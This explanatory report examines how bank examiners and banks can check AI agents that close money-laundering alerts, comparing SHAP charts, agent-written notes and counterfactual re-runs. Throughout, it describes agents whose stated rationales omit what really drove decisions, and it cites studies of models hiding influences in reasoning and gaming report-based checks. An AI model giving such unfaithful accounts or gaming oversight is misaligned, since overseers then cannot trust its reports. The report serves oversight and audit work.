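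A simulated agent that always chose the best-scoring report hid 36.9 percent of the factors when its report determined which factors were checked, and none when it did not. Reserving a tenth of the checks for factors chosen regardless of the report made about 98 percent of its reports truthful. Five language models behaved similarly when shown the payoffs, but much less so when they had to work out the incentive themselves.

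A bank's agent receives no such score, so the result applies better to the people who write its instructions. They see which notes reviewers send back and can adjust the template until reviewers return fewer. Choosing part of the review sample at random, regardless of the notes' content, removes the incentive to leave the tag out.

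## What can a bank examiner do with each kind of explanation?

An examiner who reads the café's alert months after the agent closed it probably picked it from a list. The file contains the alert, the score, the agent's note, the records the agent fetched and perhaps a SHAP chart, and the examiner has many other files to review.

A bank examination can involve a team of up to a dozen people and take six to twelve weeks, according to the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), a research group at the London School of Economics. Examiners request information, ask the bank follow-up questions, and have to document the basis for their conclusions. By mid-2026 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had made AI a standing topic in routine examinations. Tolomia (2026), drawing on a Reuters report, describes these discussions as mainly fact-finding,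 and the agencies had not told banks to adopt particular practices.

### How examiners test alert decisions

US examiners use a shared manual, published by the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), on the Bank Secrecy Act, the main American anti-money-laundering law. Under the 2014 edition, an examiner samples customer accounts and the bank's decisions on them, including decisions not to file a SAR. For each customer, the examiner reads the account-opening documents and some recent statements, looks for unusual activity, and checks whether that activity is typical for the customer. The examiner then judges whether the bank's decision was reasonable and supported by the evidence.

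The manual treats the decision to file a SAR as a subjective judgment, so examiners focus on the bank's decision-making process and use individual cases to test it. If a bank follows a sound process and decides not to file, examiners should not criticise the decision unless the failure to file is significant or they find evidence of bad faith.

The decision to close the café alert would probably pass examination. An examiner could match the invoice to the wires, compare this summer's cash with last summer's, and conclude that the records support the decision. The agent's note would speed up this check by showing which records to open, but the examiner could reach the same conclusion without it. The SHAP chart would add little, since it contains neither the invoice nor the season.

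The process is harder to judge. The examiner can see the premium-service tag in the customer file, but no record shows whether the tag influenced the agent.

Reading more files helps only if some notes disclose the tag's influence. Under the earlier assumption, the tag affected 100 of 1,000 similar closures, and the agent's notes mentioned this in 25. A random sample of 40 would contain, on average, four closures that the tag affected and one note that mentions it. About 36 percent of such samples would contain no note that mentions the tag, compared with about 7 percent of samples of 100.

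### US rules do not require the note

A bank also has no obligation to write the note when it decides not to file a SAR, according to answers that FinCEN (2025) published with the federal bank supervisors on 9 October. FinCEN encouraged such records in 2006 but never required them. If a bank chooses to keep one, a short statement will usually be enough, although in a more complex investigation the bank might record the factors it considered. The answers clarify existing law and do not change it.

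Closing the café's alert without explanation would therefore not, by itself, break a US documentation rule, though the bank's own policy might still require a note. FinCEN expects internal policies to be risk-based and reasonably designed to find and report suspicious activity, and an examiner can ask whether staff followed them. Most banks that use agents will have records anyway, because the software writes them at almost no cost.

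The law requires the least documentation for alerts that are closed without a suspicious activity report (SAR), where an examiner might most want help. A filed SAR contains a narrative of the suspicious activity, and the bank must keep the supporting documents. Most alerts are closed, and for those the bank may have only the records its own policy requires.

FinCEN's preference for brevity could make a note easier to check. An examiner can verify both claims in "Invoice matches the wires; summer cash in line with last year" against the records. A page about how the agent weighed the evidence contains many more claims, some of which nobody can verify from the file. A bank that wanted short notes could ask the agent for findings with links to the records and have the analyst who confirms the closure state the reason for it.

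A bank must file a SAR for activity of $5,000 or more when it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer arranged the transactions to avoid the reporting rules. Deposits close to the $10,000 reporting threshold do not by themselves create that duty. A SHAP chart can show that deposits just under the threshold raised a score, but it cannot show the customer's purpose, on which the duty depends.

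If a language model writing up the chart wrongly adds that the café split its deposits to avoid reporting thresholds, the bank has a suspicion of structuring on file that perhaps no analyst held. An examiner who finds that sentence beside a closed alert could reasonably ask why the bank didn't report the café.

### Which guidance covers which explanation

In the United States, the rule that raised the café's alert, the model that scored it and the agent that closed it fall under different guidance.

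| Part of the café's case | Interagency guidance, April 2026 | OCC framework, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule on cash deposits | Outside it, because a fixed rule is not a "model" | Not its main target |
| Scoring model and its SHAP chart | Covered; interpretability measures are one possible check | Refers examiners to the April principles |
| Agent and its note | Excluded as generative or agentic AI | Covered, with explainability as one risk factor |

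The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, addresses the risk that a bank makes bad decisions because of a faulty or misused model. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They list interpretability measures and comparison with other models among the ways to assess whether a model's design is sound. A bank could therefore validate its alert-scoring model without SHAP. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act on legal violations or unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk.

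The April guidance also replaced a 2021 statement specifically on models used in anti-money-laundering compliance. In an accompanying bulletin, the OCC (2026) withdrew its handbook booklet on model risk, which had said more about explanations. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the OCC expected examiners to check whether a bank's risk ratings for its models accounted for explainability, and expected a determination of whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its use. An examiner looking at SHAP charts in late 2026 therefore has less official text on explainability to work from than a year earlier.

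The gap for agents lasted about six months. In May, Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), a law firm's summary, reported that the OCC had listed a lack of explainability among the difficulties of advanced AI, and that the three agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI and model risk. On 4 November the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its own examiners. "Super intelligence" is the term the federal government now uses for what it previously called artificial intelligence.

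The OCC divides its supervisory framework for AI into sixteen components and wants closer scrutiny of agents whose failure would have more serious consequences. A simple agent that can move money may need tighter control than a sophisticated one that only drafts text. Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, and banks are to manage its risks within their existing frameworks. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) notes that the wording is mostly permissive, describing what a bank "may" or "could" do. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) says that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework.

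The framework applies to the banks the OCC supervises. These include BMO's American subsidiary but not Amalgamated Bank, which has a New York State charter, so two of the first banks to adopt the FIS agent have different examiners.

### Explanation, traceability and records in the OCC framework

The OCC includes explainability among the factors for deciding how risky a use of AI is. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the test is whether someone can trace an output to a rationale sufficient for the bank's legal obligations. Its example is the notice a lender must send explaining why it refused credit.

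That test suits lending better than alert closures. A refused borrower is entitled to the reasons, so the law sets a standard for the rationale. The café has no such entitlement, and FinCEN does not require the bank to document its decision not to file. If the examiner applies the test literally, almost any rationale would be sufficient, because the legal obligation is slight.

The test also doesn't specify what it means to trace an output to a rationale. The closure of the café's alert is easy to trace to the note, which appears beside it in the log and gives a reason. But the log would look the same if the tag had led the agent to close the alert.

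An examiner can also draw on other parts of the OCC's framework. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that the OCC warns that the complexity and opacity of AI can make it harder to explain an outcome or detect non-compliance. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that the OCC lists transaction monitoring among the areas where compliance questions may arise, so its concerns clearly extend to alert agents.

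The OCC makes documentation and auditability one of its sixteen components and groups it with testing, vendor risk and internal audit as sources of assurance that controls keep working. According to the National Law Review, the framework points towards records sufficient to reconstruct significant AI actions. Greenberg Traurig advises banks to keep the inputs, sources and tool calls behind material outputs. For the café, those records would show that the agent opened the invoice and the customer file, and in what order. An examiner could use them to reconstruct what the agent read and did, and anyone rerunning the case would need the same information.

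The OCC suggests that a bank define an agent's permitted use in terms that can be tested, including the data it may access. This may be the most useful component for an examiner, although it does not mention explanations. According to Mayer Brown, activity outside that purpose may count as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable. For example, a bank could write that a customer's commercial status must play no part in a disposition. If the premium tag then influenced the decision to close the café's alert, the examiner could report a control failure, even though the invoice was genuine and the trade was seasonal. Without such a rule, the examiner would have to argue from general principles that the influence was improper.

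The framework also covers the people who approve an agent's work. A reviewer may need the expertise, information, capacity and authority to reject an action, and Greenberg Traurig reports the OCC's concern that approving outputs in high volumes can undermine the review. This matters for alerts because most of the savings that banks hope for come from analysts spending less time on each one. If an analyst used to spend 20 minutes on a Level 1 alert and the agent cuts that by 90 percent, the analyst has two minutes to decide whether to confirm the closure, which is enough to read the note and perhaps open the invoice.

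The OCC expects to revise the framework regularly. It used AI to help prepare the document and reports that a human reviewed, edited and approved the text. A bank would offer much the same assurance for an agent's note.

### The view from Basel, Bern and Abu Dhabi

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, writing for the Bank for International Settlements' institute for financial supervisors, show that authorities define explainability differently. US agencies have defined it as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority describes it as the degree to which people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. A SHAP chart comes closer to the US definition. A plain-language note comes closer to the British one, but it could satisfy readers that they understand the model while misdescribing how the model uses its inputs.

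Pérez-Cruz and colleagues consider SHAP and LIME useful for models that are too complex to follow directly. They also warn that these methods' explanations can misrepresent the model, change drastically after small changes in the data, or seem plausible while misleading the reader. Since a single method may not be informative enough, they suggest that supervisors may need to require several. An examiner could then check each explanation against the others, but would have to reconcile them when they disagree.

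They are more cautious about language models. They warn that a model's step-by-step reasoning may be appealing and resemble a person's without reflecting how the model reached its conclusion, and that banks that buy a model from an outside company may never learn how it was trained. They propose compensating for weak explanations with other safeguards, such as closer monitoring, human oversight and automatic mechanisms that halt a model in extreme conditions.

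The paper distinguishes explanations of a model's overall behaviour from explanations of single outputs, and suggests that supervisors and validators need the first kind more. That kind suits an examiner's job better than the usual chart attached to each alert. One chart shows why the café scored 0.70, but to find out whether the scoring model relies on something it shouldn't, an examiner would want the attributions for thousands of alerts and the background data used to compute them.

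The Swiss supervisor, FINMA, comes closest to asking for evidence of behaviour. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that FINMA looked at explainability in greater depth where a firm had to justify its decisions to clients, auditors or FINMA itself, and that it assessed what drives an application and how the application behaves under different conditions. A note on the café would not show how the agent behaves under different conditions, so a bank would have to run the agent on changed files and show what happened.

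The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates is stricter about bought-in models. Its standards treat a third-party model as unfit for purpose if the bank using it does not fully understand it. Read literally, that would rule out most agents built on a commercial language model, because the bank has no access to the model's workings. Singapore's central bank has observed a general lack of established methods for explaining generative AI output, so a supervisor who insisted on a full explanation would be asking for something the industry does not yet know how to produce.

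### What experiments with analysts have found

Examiners get little help from research on whether these explanations improve anyone's judgment. The most relevant experiments predate language-model agents and studied the analysts who decide alerts, not examiners.

In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (2019), Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy asked 159 people with basic knowledge of explainable machine learning to judge whether a model's alerts were correct, with SHAP explanations for only some of them. The explanations influenced how participants reasoned, but the model's confidence score remained a leading source of evidence. Participants' performance did not differ significantly between alerts with and without explanations.

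Jesus and colleagues tested explanations with working fraud analysts in *How Can I Choose an Explainer?* (2021). They used real transactions and a model already in use, but only a very small group of analysts. The analysts saw the transaction data alone, then the data with the model's score, and finally the data and score with an explanation from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, a method for tree models. They were most accurate, and slowest, with the data alone. Showing them the score reduced their accuracy, and adding an explanation recovered only some of the loss.

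In 2022, Amarasinghe and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the earlier study, changed its design to match the analysts' actual work more closely. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, they found no evidence that any of the three explanation methods added value. They concluded that seemingly trivial design choices can produce misleading results, which is a reason to be careful with the 2021 findings.

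Together, the three studies give a bank little ground for claiming that SHAP charts improve alert decisions, though they do not rule out other uses, such as finding a fault in the scoring model. They also suggest that the score itself strongly influences whoever sees it, and an examiner who sees 0.70 at the top of a file may be influenced in the same way.

Studies from 2025 and 2026 include language-model text but mostly measure opinion. Six investigators rated SAR drafts from Naik and colleagues' system. In Na and colleagues' study, a panel of professionals compared explanations for two cryptocurrency cases. OCBC's month of live use had no comparison group without narratives. None of these studies measured whether the text helped a professional catch a wrong decision.

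No published experiment seems to have tested bank examiners with either kind of explanation. Results from analysts may not carry over to examiners, because an analyst decides under time pressure whether an alert matters, while an examiner reviews someone else's decision later, with more of the account's history available and a duty to document any criticism.

A simple experiment could test how well these explanations help examiners. Researchers could give examiners closed alerts, half of which contained a planted cause, such as a commercial tag, that was shown to have changed the agent's disposition. One group would get only the records, another would also get the agent's notes, and a third would get the records and SHAP charts of the scores. Researchers would measure how often each group raised a concern about the right files and how long it took. If the group with notes did worse than the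 group with only the records, supervisors would have a reason to read the notes last.

### The chart and the note side by side

The table sets out how far each document takes an examiner who has the café's file.

| What the examiner wants to know | SHAP chart of the score | Agent's note |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the alert score 0.70? | Answers this, relative to the background data | Usually silent |
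| Do the records support the closure? | Silent, since the invoice was not a feature | Points to records the examiner can check |
| What led the agent to close it? | Silent | Offers an answer that the file can't confirm |
| Does the bank treat similar customers alike? | Only for scores, and only across many alerts | Only by comparing many notes |

Examiners need training to read the attribution chart. A line might read "cash_in_30d +1.45", and an examiner has to know that this is the month's cash total, that 1.45 is on a log-odds scale, and that it compares the café with a particular set of other customers. The model's developers chose the feature names, and some will have no obvious counterpart in the bank's policies. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues say that supervisors will have to train their staff to understand what firms submit, and they admit that this will be difficult, since even models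 that are simple by design can be hard to follow.

Feature-attribution charts can be hard to read, but an examiner who doesn't understand one knows it and will ask someone. The bank can then supply the settings, and a specialist at the supervisor can recompute the values. This is slow, but it shows whether the recomputed values match the bank's.

Examiners need no training to read the note, because it resembles the analysts' notes they have reviewed for years. It describes customers, invoices and seasons in the vocabulary of the bank's own procedures. But readers may also trust it more than they should. The members of the public who read Martens and colleagues' narratives found most of them convincing without seeing the values behind them. Examiners are more sceptical by profession, but a note about the café would give them no visible reason for doubt, because everything in it that they can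 check is true.

Analysts' notes can also leave out the real reason for a decision, so the old files were less informative than they looked. The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 that people often misreport the causes of their own behaviour, and an analyst who went easy on a premium client would be unlikely to write it down. But an examiner can interview the analyst, ask about other premium clients and compare the answers with colleagues' accounts. The analyst is also answerable for the decision. If the examiner questions a language-model agent, it will only write another rationale, with the same weakness as the first.

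In some ways, an examiner can check an agent more thoroughly than an analyst. The bank can keep every record the agent read and every tool call it made, which no analyst's file contains. It can also give the agent the same file again, whereas an analyst would remember the case. An examiner who reviews the agent's note like an analyst's, without using these records or reruns, gets neither advantage.

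For a chart, an examiner can ask for the full table of shares, the background data, the model version and a plain-language list of features. For a note, the examiner can ask for the log of what the agent read, the rejected drafts, the instructions in force on the day and any tests the bank has run on how the agent behaves when a file changes. An examiner who reads the statements, the invoice and the customer file before the note can form an independent view of the closure. The small 2021 fraud experiment gives this some support, because its analysts were most accurate before they saw the model's output.

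If an analyst confirmed the closure, the examiner can also check the log, which should show how long the analyst had the case open, which records the analyst viewed and how often that analyst overrules the agent. An analyst who confirmed 300 closures in a day and rejected none was probably approving the agent's notes without reviewing the cases, and the examiner would have to treat the agent's rationale as the only reasoning behind the decision.

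## How can a bank find out what drove a disposition?

The café's file can't show an examiner why the agent closed the alert, but the bank still has the agent and can test how it behaves. For that it needs a meaning of "drove" that a test could prove wrong. An input drove a decision if altering that input, and nothing else, would have changed the decision or made a different one more likely. "More likely" belongs in the definition because the same agent may close an alert on one run and escalate it on the next. The effect of an item in the file is therefore a difference between two rates:

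$$\text{effect of an item} = P(\text{close} \mid \text{file}) - P(\text{close} \mid \text{file with the item changed})$$

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) measure the influence of facts in a question in much the same way in *Walk the Talk?*. They asked GPT-3.5 100 times which of two candidates, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman, was better qualified to be a nurse, and it chose the woman 74 percent of the time. When they swapped only the genders, it still chose the woman, now the 54-year-old, 70 percent of the time. Its explanations often cited skills and age but never gender. Someone reading any one explanation would have had no reason to object, since skills and age are sensible reasons to give.

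The definition applies whether or not the decision was right, and the bank can use it without understanding the model's calculations. Unlike Shapley values, the effects of different items need not add up to a fixed total.

### The café's alert, run 150 times

A counterfactual re-run has five steps:

1. Save everything the agent had in front of it, including its instructions and every record it fetched.
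2. Run the unchanged case many times and count the closures.
3. Change one item in the file.
4. Run the changed case the same number of times.
5. Compare the two closure rates, allowing for chance.

Suppose the bank tests the invoice that the café note cites and the premium-service tag that the note omits, running each version 50 times. The numbers are invented.

| Version of the file | Closures in 50 runs | Closure rate | Drop | 95% interval for the drop |
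|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 46 | 92% | | |
| Without the invoice | 45 | 90% | 2 points | −9 to 13 |
| Without the premium tag | 31 | 62% | 30 points | 15 to 45 |

The interval shows how far chance alone could have moved the result. If $p_1$ is the closure rate for the unchanged file, $p_2$ the rate for the changed file and $n$ the number of runs of each, the usual formula is:

$$(p_1 - p_2) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

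For the tag, this gives:

$$0.30 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.92 \times 0.08}{50} + \frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{50}} = 0.30 \pm 0.154$$

The formula gives 0.02 ± 0.112 for the invoice. It is only approximate when rates are close to 100 percent, but a method better suited to such rates gives similar intervals, −10 to 14 and 14 to 45 percentage points.

The interval for the tag lies well above zero, so the bank can conclude that the tag made closure more likely. The interval for the invoice includes both zero and a drop of 13 points, so the bank can't conclude that the invoice had no effect. It can say that removing the invoice changed much less than the note would lead a reader to expect. Narrowing the margin to 5 points either way would take about 250 runs of each version.

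If a bank ran the file only once without the tag to save money, it would probably be misled. There is a 62 percent chance that the agent would close the alert again, and the bank would then conclude that the tag made no difference.

Without the tag, the agent would have closed the alert in about 31 of 50 runs. If the tag never causes the agent to escalate, about 15 of the 46 closures with the tag, or one in three, depended on it. Even after 150 runs, the bank can't tell whether the original closure was one of these. It can truthfully record that the tag raised the chance of closure by about 30 points, but not that the café would have been escalated without it.

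The bank should also keep the notes from the unchanged runs. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, call an explanation incomplete if it omits something that influenced the answer and unsound if it cites something that did not. If all 50 notes cite the invoice and none mentions the tag, the omission is systematic, and the agent's notes in other files probably have the same gap.

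### What to save, and where to restart

A bank is most likely to skip the runs with unchanged inputs, because it already has the original disposition. It needs them because a model can reach different decisions on the same alert. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) tested agents on 50 invented compliance alerts, with tools for checking sanctions, looking up the customer and calculating a risk score. The agents could escalate, dismiss or investigate, and each model attempted every alert three or eight times. The share of alerts on which a model gave the same decision every time ranged from 68 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 100 percent for Qwen 2.5 7B.

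Such figures depend heavily on the number of attempts. An agent that gives its usual answer 90 percent of the time will give the same answer every time on 73 percent of alerts over three attempts, but on only 43 percent over eight. A vendor that reports identical answers over three runs has therefore given little evidence that its agent is consistent.

The model may give different answers to the same input even when its temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choice, is set to zero. In *LLM Output Drift* (2025), which covered several financial tasks, GPT-OSS-120B was consistent only 12.5 percent of the time at temperature zero, while two much smaller models were perfectly consistent. OCBC chose GPT-OSS-120B for its narratives.

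To repeat the case, the bank needs the model version, instructions, tool definitions, settings and returned records. Saved records can mislead. Khatchadourian's logs listed a temperature of zero for the Claude models, although the requests had omitted the setting. When the software couldn't find a decision in a model's answer, it filled in the last option on the list, and the logs didn't mark these substitutions. If a bank's software recorded unreadable answers as "escalate", they would look like an effect of whatever item the bank had just removed.

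The record also has to be complete. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian (2026) deleted either the first tool call or every tool call from the records of 48 runs. Repeated runs still appeared to agree perfectly, because every record had lost the same calls. Checking for required tool names caught the deletions in half the records. Comparing the records with a separate log, kept at the point where the tools ran, caught all the deletions. If the call for the customer file is missing from the record, a bank would not know to test the tag.

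The bank must also choose where in the agent's run to restart. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) describes deleting one document from an agent's search results and replaying from that step, with everything before it unchanged. For the café, the bank should replay from the point where the customer file arrives and discard whatever the agent wrote afterwards.

Deleting the tag but keeping the reasoning that followed it would hide much of the tag's effect. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that favoured a wrong answer. They selected 40 chains of thought that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint, gave the model the opening part of its old reasoning, and let it continue 100 times. The more of the old reasoning they kept, the more often the model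 chose the hinted answer. The hint had shaped which facts the model chose and how willing it was to reconsider, and the old reasoning still carried that influence. Similarly, if the agent had written "long-standing client, low concern" after reading the tag, that sentence would still influence the disposition after the tag was deleted.

### A published test on money-laundering alerts

Torres and colleagues built counterfactual checks into an alert-triage system in their April 2026 study. For each alert, software gathers policy guidance, customer information, alert triggers, transactions and similar past cases, and numbers each item. The language model must choose whether to dismiss, monitor or escalate the alert, and cite an item for every paragraph of its rationale. A verifier rejects invented citations and mismatched figures, and the model tries again.

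The counterfactual checks start with the facts that the language model gave as its reasons. The model proposes small edits to those facts, such as removing a structuring pattern or lowering a counterparty's risk rating, and software discards impossible edits, such as negative amounts. A separate validator, which can be a set of rules or a small scoring model, determines whether each edit should matter. The language model then runs again on the edited case, and its new rationale has to fit the altered facts. Other checks are removal tests like those described earlier.

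Torres and colleagues compared the system with five others. PR-AUC summarises how well a system ranks suspicious alerts above harmless ones. Random guessing gives a PR-AUC roughly equal to the share of alerts that are suspicious, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Precision is the share of escalated alerts that were suspicious, and recall is the share of suspicious alerts that the system escalated. F1 combines precision and recall.

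| System | PR-AUC | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules or score threshold | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Boosted trees | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Graph neural network | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Language model alone | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Language model with retrieved evidence | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Full system with counterfactual checks | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.62 |

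The language model alone did worse than boosted trees, and retrieved evidence accounted for most of its improvement. The full system's notes had a rate of inconsistent figures of 0.03, against 0.11 for the language model alone, and a rate of invented policy of 0.02, against 0.14. For 58 percent of alerts, the full system found a valid small edit that would reverse the outcome. It scored 0.76 on the removal test, a measure Torres and colleagues call counterfactual faithfulness.

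These checks would not have found the café's problem. The edits come from the model's stated reasons, and the agent never mentioned the premium tag, so the system would not have tried removing it. An edit also counts as valid partly because it changes the validator's score, which shows what affects the validator, not what affected the language model. The procedure describes a re-run for each edit but no repeated runs of the unchanged case, so some apparent effects may be due to chance. Torres and colleagues planned a test with irrelevant edits, which would have helped measure this, but their results don't include it.

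The data also limited the study. *A synthetic data set to benchmark anti-money laundering methods* (Jensen, Ferwerda and colleagues, 2023) introduced SynthAML, the study's main dataset. SynthAML contains the study's 20,000 artificial alerts, modelled on real ones at the Danish bank Spar Nord, and more than 16 million transactions, each with a time, direction, type and size. It has no counterparties, customer files or invoices, and the original alerts all concerned private individuals, so nothing in it resembles the café. Torres and colleagues also used AMLSim, a simulator that plants known laundering patterns among ordinary payments, and considered a set of Bitcoin transactions as an optional extra. The customer details and counterparties in the evidence bundles must have come from a simulator or from text written for the test.

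About 17 percent of SynthAML's alerts led to a report, a much higher share than banks usually see. The dataset's dates are accurate only to the quarter, so Jensen and colleagues warn researchers to divide the data at quarter boundaries. Torres and colleagues instead trained on the earliest 70 percent of alerts, a split that would fall on a quarter boundary only by chance.

Torres and colleagues' accuracy figures are also hard to reconcile with earlier results. Jensen and colleagues' boosted trees had a ROC-AUC of 64 on SynthAML's test data, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. If 17 percent of the test alerts were suspicious, the precision and recall that Torres and colleagues report for boosted trees would imply a ROC-AUC of at least about 74. Different features could explain part of the gap, or the simulated laundering patterns may have been easier to spot. Torres and colleagues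 report one set of results, without separating the datasets or the two language models they say they tried. Their study is good evidence that a bank can automate such checks, but weaker evidence of how the checks would perform on real alerts. They recommend trying the system on a bank's own past alerts without letting it affect any decision.

### Where a re-run can mislead

Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a model may react to the oddness of an edited file. Clumsy edits can also hide an effect. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences into models' reasoning in a scenario where the models sometimes resorted to blackmail. Handwritten sentences and sentences copied from the same model's other attempts made little difference on average. Sentences the model generated afresh at the same point in its reasoning had larger effects.

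The bank can partly remedy this by replacing an item with an ordinary value, such as changing "premium" to "standard", a tag that thousands of other customers have. Matton and colleagues had a language model replace some facts and remove others. The bank can also make a harmless change, such as a new telephone number, and run that version 50 times. If closures fall by as much as they did when the tag was removed, the agent is probably reacting to the edit itself.

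If two items are each enough to produce the same decision, removing either one alone changes nothing, and the bank wrongly concludes that neither mattered. The café's invoice could be such an item. Suppose the bank removes both the invoice and the tag, and the agent closes the alert in only 12 of 50 runs.

| Closures in 50 runs | Invoice in the file | Invoice removed |
|---|---|---|
| Tag in the file | 46 | 45 |
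| Tag removed | 31 | 12 |

When the tag is present, removing the invoice hardly changes the closure rate. Without the tag, removing the invoice lowers the rate from 62 to 24 percent, a drop of 38 points with an interval of about 20 to 56. The agent could use the invoice but didn't need it when the tag was present. The note is therefore a more accurate description of how the agent would treat an ordinary customer than of how it treated this one.

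Testing every pair becomes impractical as the number of items grows. Ten items make 45 pairs, and 300 items make 44,850. A bank could test only pairs drawn from items that the note cites, items that support the same conclusion, and items that must not count under its policy.

The agent may also fetch different records on different runs. In the July 2026 tests in *DFAH-Bench*, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 each went through 100 invented cases three times, half of them compliance alerts. On average, 94 to 95 percent of their decisions matched the most common one for the case, but their full sequences of tool calls, including inputs and results, matched only 45 to 52 percent of the time. In one data-quality case, Sonnet used the same four tools in the same order on all three runs and escalated each time. But on one run it worded a search differently and missed a history of 50 similar cases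 that the other two runs found.

Freezing the records that the agent originally fetched solves the problem of variation, but it hides any effect of the tag on what the agent looked for. To measure that effect, the bank has to let the agent search again. A changed agent may then request data that the original run did not, so the replay needs a rule for what to return. The best source would be a copy of the bank's systems as they stood on the day of the original run, but few banks are likely to keep one for every alert.

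Fixing the searches in advance removes much of the difficulty. Khatchadourian also tested two small models on a reconciliation task in which every case required the same four lookups. Both repeated their decisions and tool calls exactly in every case he could score. A bank could make the agent always fetch the customer file, account history, recent counterparties and any invoice before running any other searches.

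Testing every item on every alert would cost too much. At Starling's 17 seconds per alert, 150 runs take about 43 minutes one after another. Testing each of 300 items 50 times would take about 71 hours for a single alert. Running the tests in parallel would take less time but wouldn't reduce the cost.

Several shortcuts help:

- The bank can remove items in groups, such as all the commercial fields at once, and split up only those groups that matter. Ten groups would need 550 runs, including the unchanged ones, though opposite effects within a group could cancel out.
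- It can test a sample of alerts instead of all of them. Five runs with the premium tag and five without on each of 200 closed alerts would take 2,000 runs and show the tag's average effect on such customers. The café's own result would remain uncertain.
- It can borrow strength from similar cases. Matton and colleagues use a statistical model that assumes related facts have effects of similar size across a dataset, so that each question needs fewer runs.
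- It can use probabilities in place of repeated runs. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* describes removing one part of an agent's record and measuring how much less likely the model becomes to produce the action it actually took. This takes one calculation per item.

The probability method needs access to the model's probabilities, which is easiest if the bank runs the model itself. It also keeps the reasoning that the agent wrote after reading the item, so it can understate the item's effect for the same reason as a badly placed restart. It is most useful for choosing which items to test properly. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) proposes scoring an agent's memories, tool results and thoughts in a similar way, and then scoring individual sentences. In its example, an agent grants a refund because it remembers praise for earlier refunds. A bank's agent with a memory of past cases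 could pick up a similar habit, so its memory is also worth testing.

A vendor may change the model between the closure of an alert and the test. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that banks attach test evidence to an exact configuration, including the model version, the tools and the access rights. Each set of results would have an expiry date and a list of changes that make it void. Hsu is a former head of the OCC, but the proposal is a working draft and concerns whether agents stay within their limits, not explanations. The same rule suits a counterfactual re-run, because a result for one version is weak evidence about the next.

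A bank can't test an alert after the vendor has retired the model that handled it, even if an examiner asks about it. The bank could therefore test a sample of alerts within days of closing them, while the same model version is still available, and ask the vendor to give notice of changes. After each update, it could rerun the tests on a fixed set of old cases and compare the effects.

### Making the decision easier to explain

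Luo and colleagues change the decision to fit the explanation, whereas with the methods above the bank only investigates the decision afterwards. Their software gets an answer and an explanation from the model, deletes from the input everything the explanation did not cite as a reason, and asks the model again in a fresh session. If the café's agent cites only the invoice and the season, the software deletes the premium tag before the second run.

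On questions with planted hints, this method raised the correlation between what influenced a model and what its explanations cited from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B, and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma-4-12B. On questions designed to bring out social bias, the gains were smaller and the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Hidden influences fell by half for one model but not for Qwen3.5-9B, whose explanations cited different facts each time it answered. The method also doesn't remove cited items that had no effect.

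Unlike a hint or a biased question, an item that the agent fails to mention in an alert review may be the one that should have raised suspicion. If the café's first note ignored the change of owner, the software would delete that fact and let the agent decide without it. A bank could use the method safely only for fields that it has already decided should not count. It would be simpler to withhold those fields from the agent entirely, and then test whether related details, such as the name of a relationship manager, have the same influence.

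A more thorough change is to let the agent gather evidence but not decide. The agent would answer fixed questions about the café, each with a link to a record:

- Does a genuine invoice match the foreign wires?
- Is this month's cash within 25 percent of the same month last year?
- Has the bank checked the current owner?

Ordinary code would close the alert if all three answers were yes and otherwise send it to an analyst. Anyone could read the reason for a closure from the answers and the rule. The bank could also work out what would have happened with a different answer, without 50 runs. The premium tag could not enter the rule unless somebody wrote it in.

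A simple model could replace the rule. Logistic regression, for example, adds up weighted answers, so an analyst can see what each one contributed. Jensen and colleagues' tests suggest that this need not reduce accuracy much. On Spar Nord's real alerts, logistic regression had a ROC-AUC of 74.8 and boosted trees 75.6. Both models used default settings and 56 summaries of customers' transactions, so the result may not hold for answers drawn from invoices and customer files.

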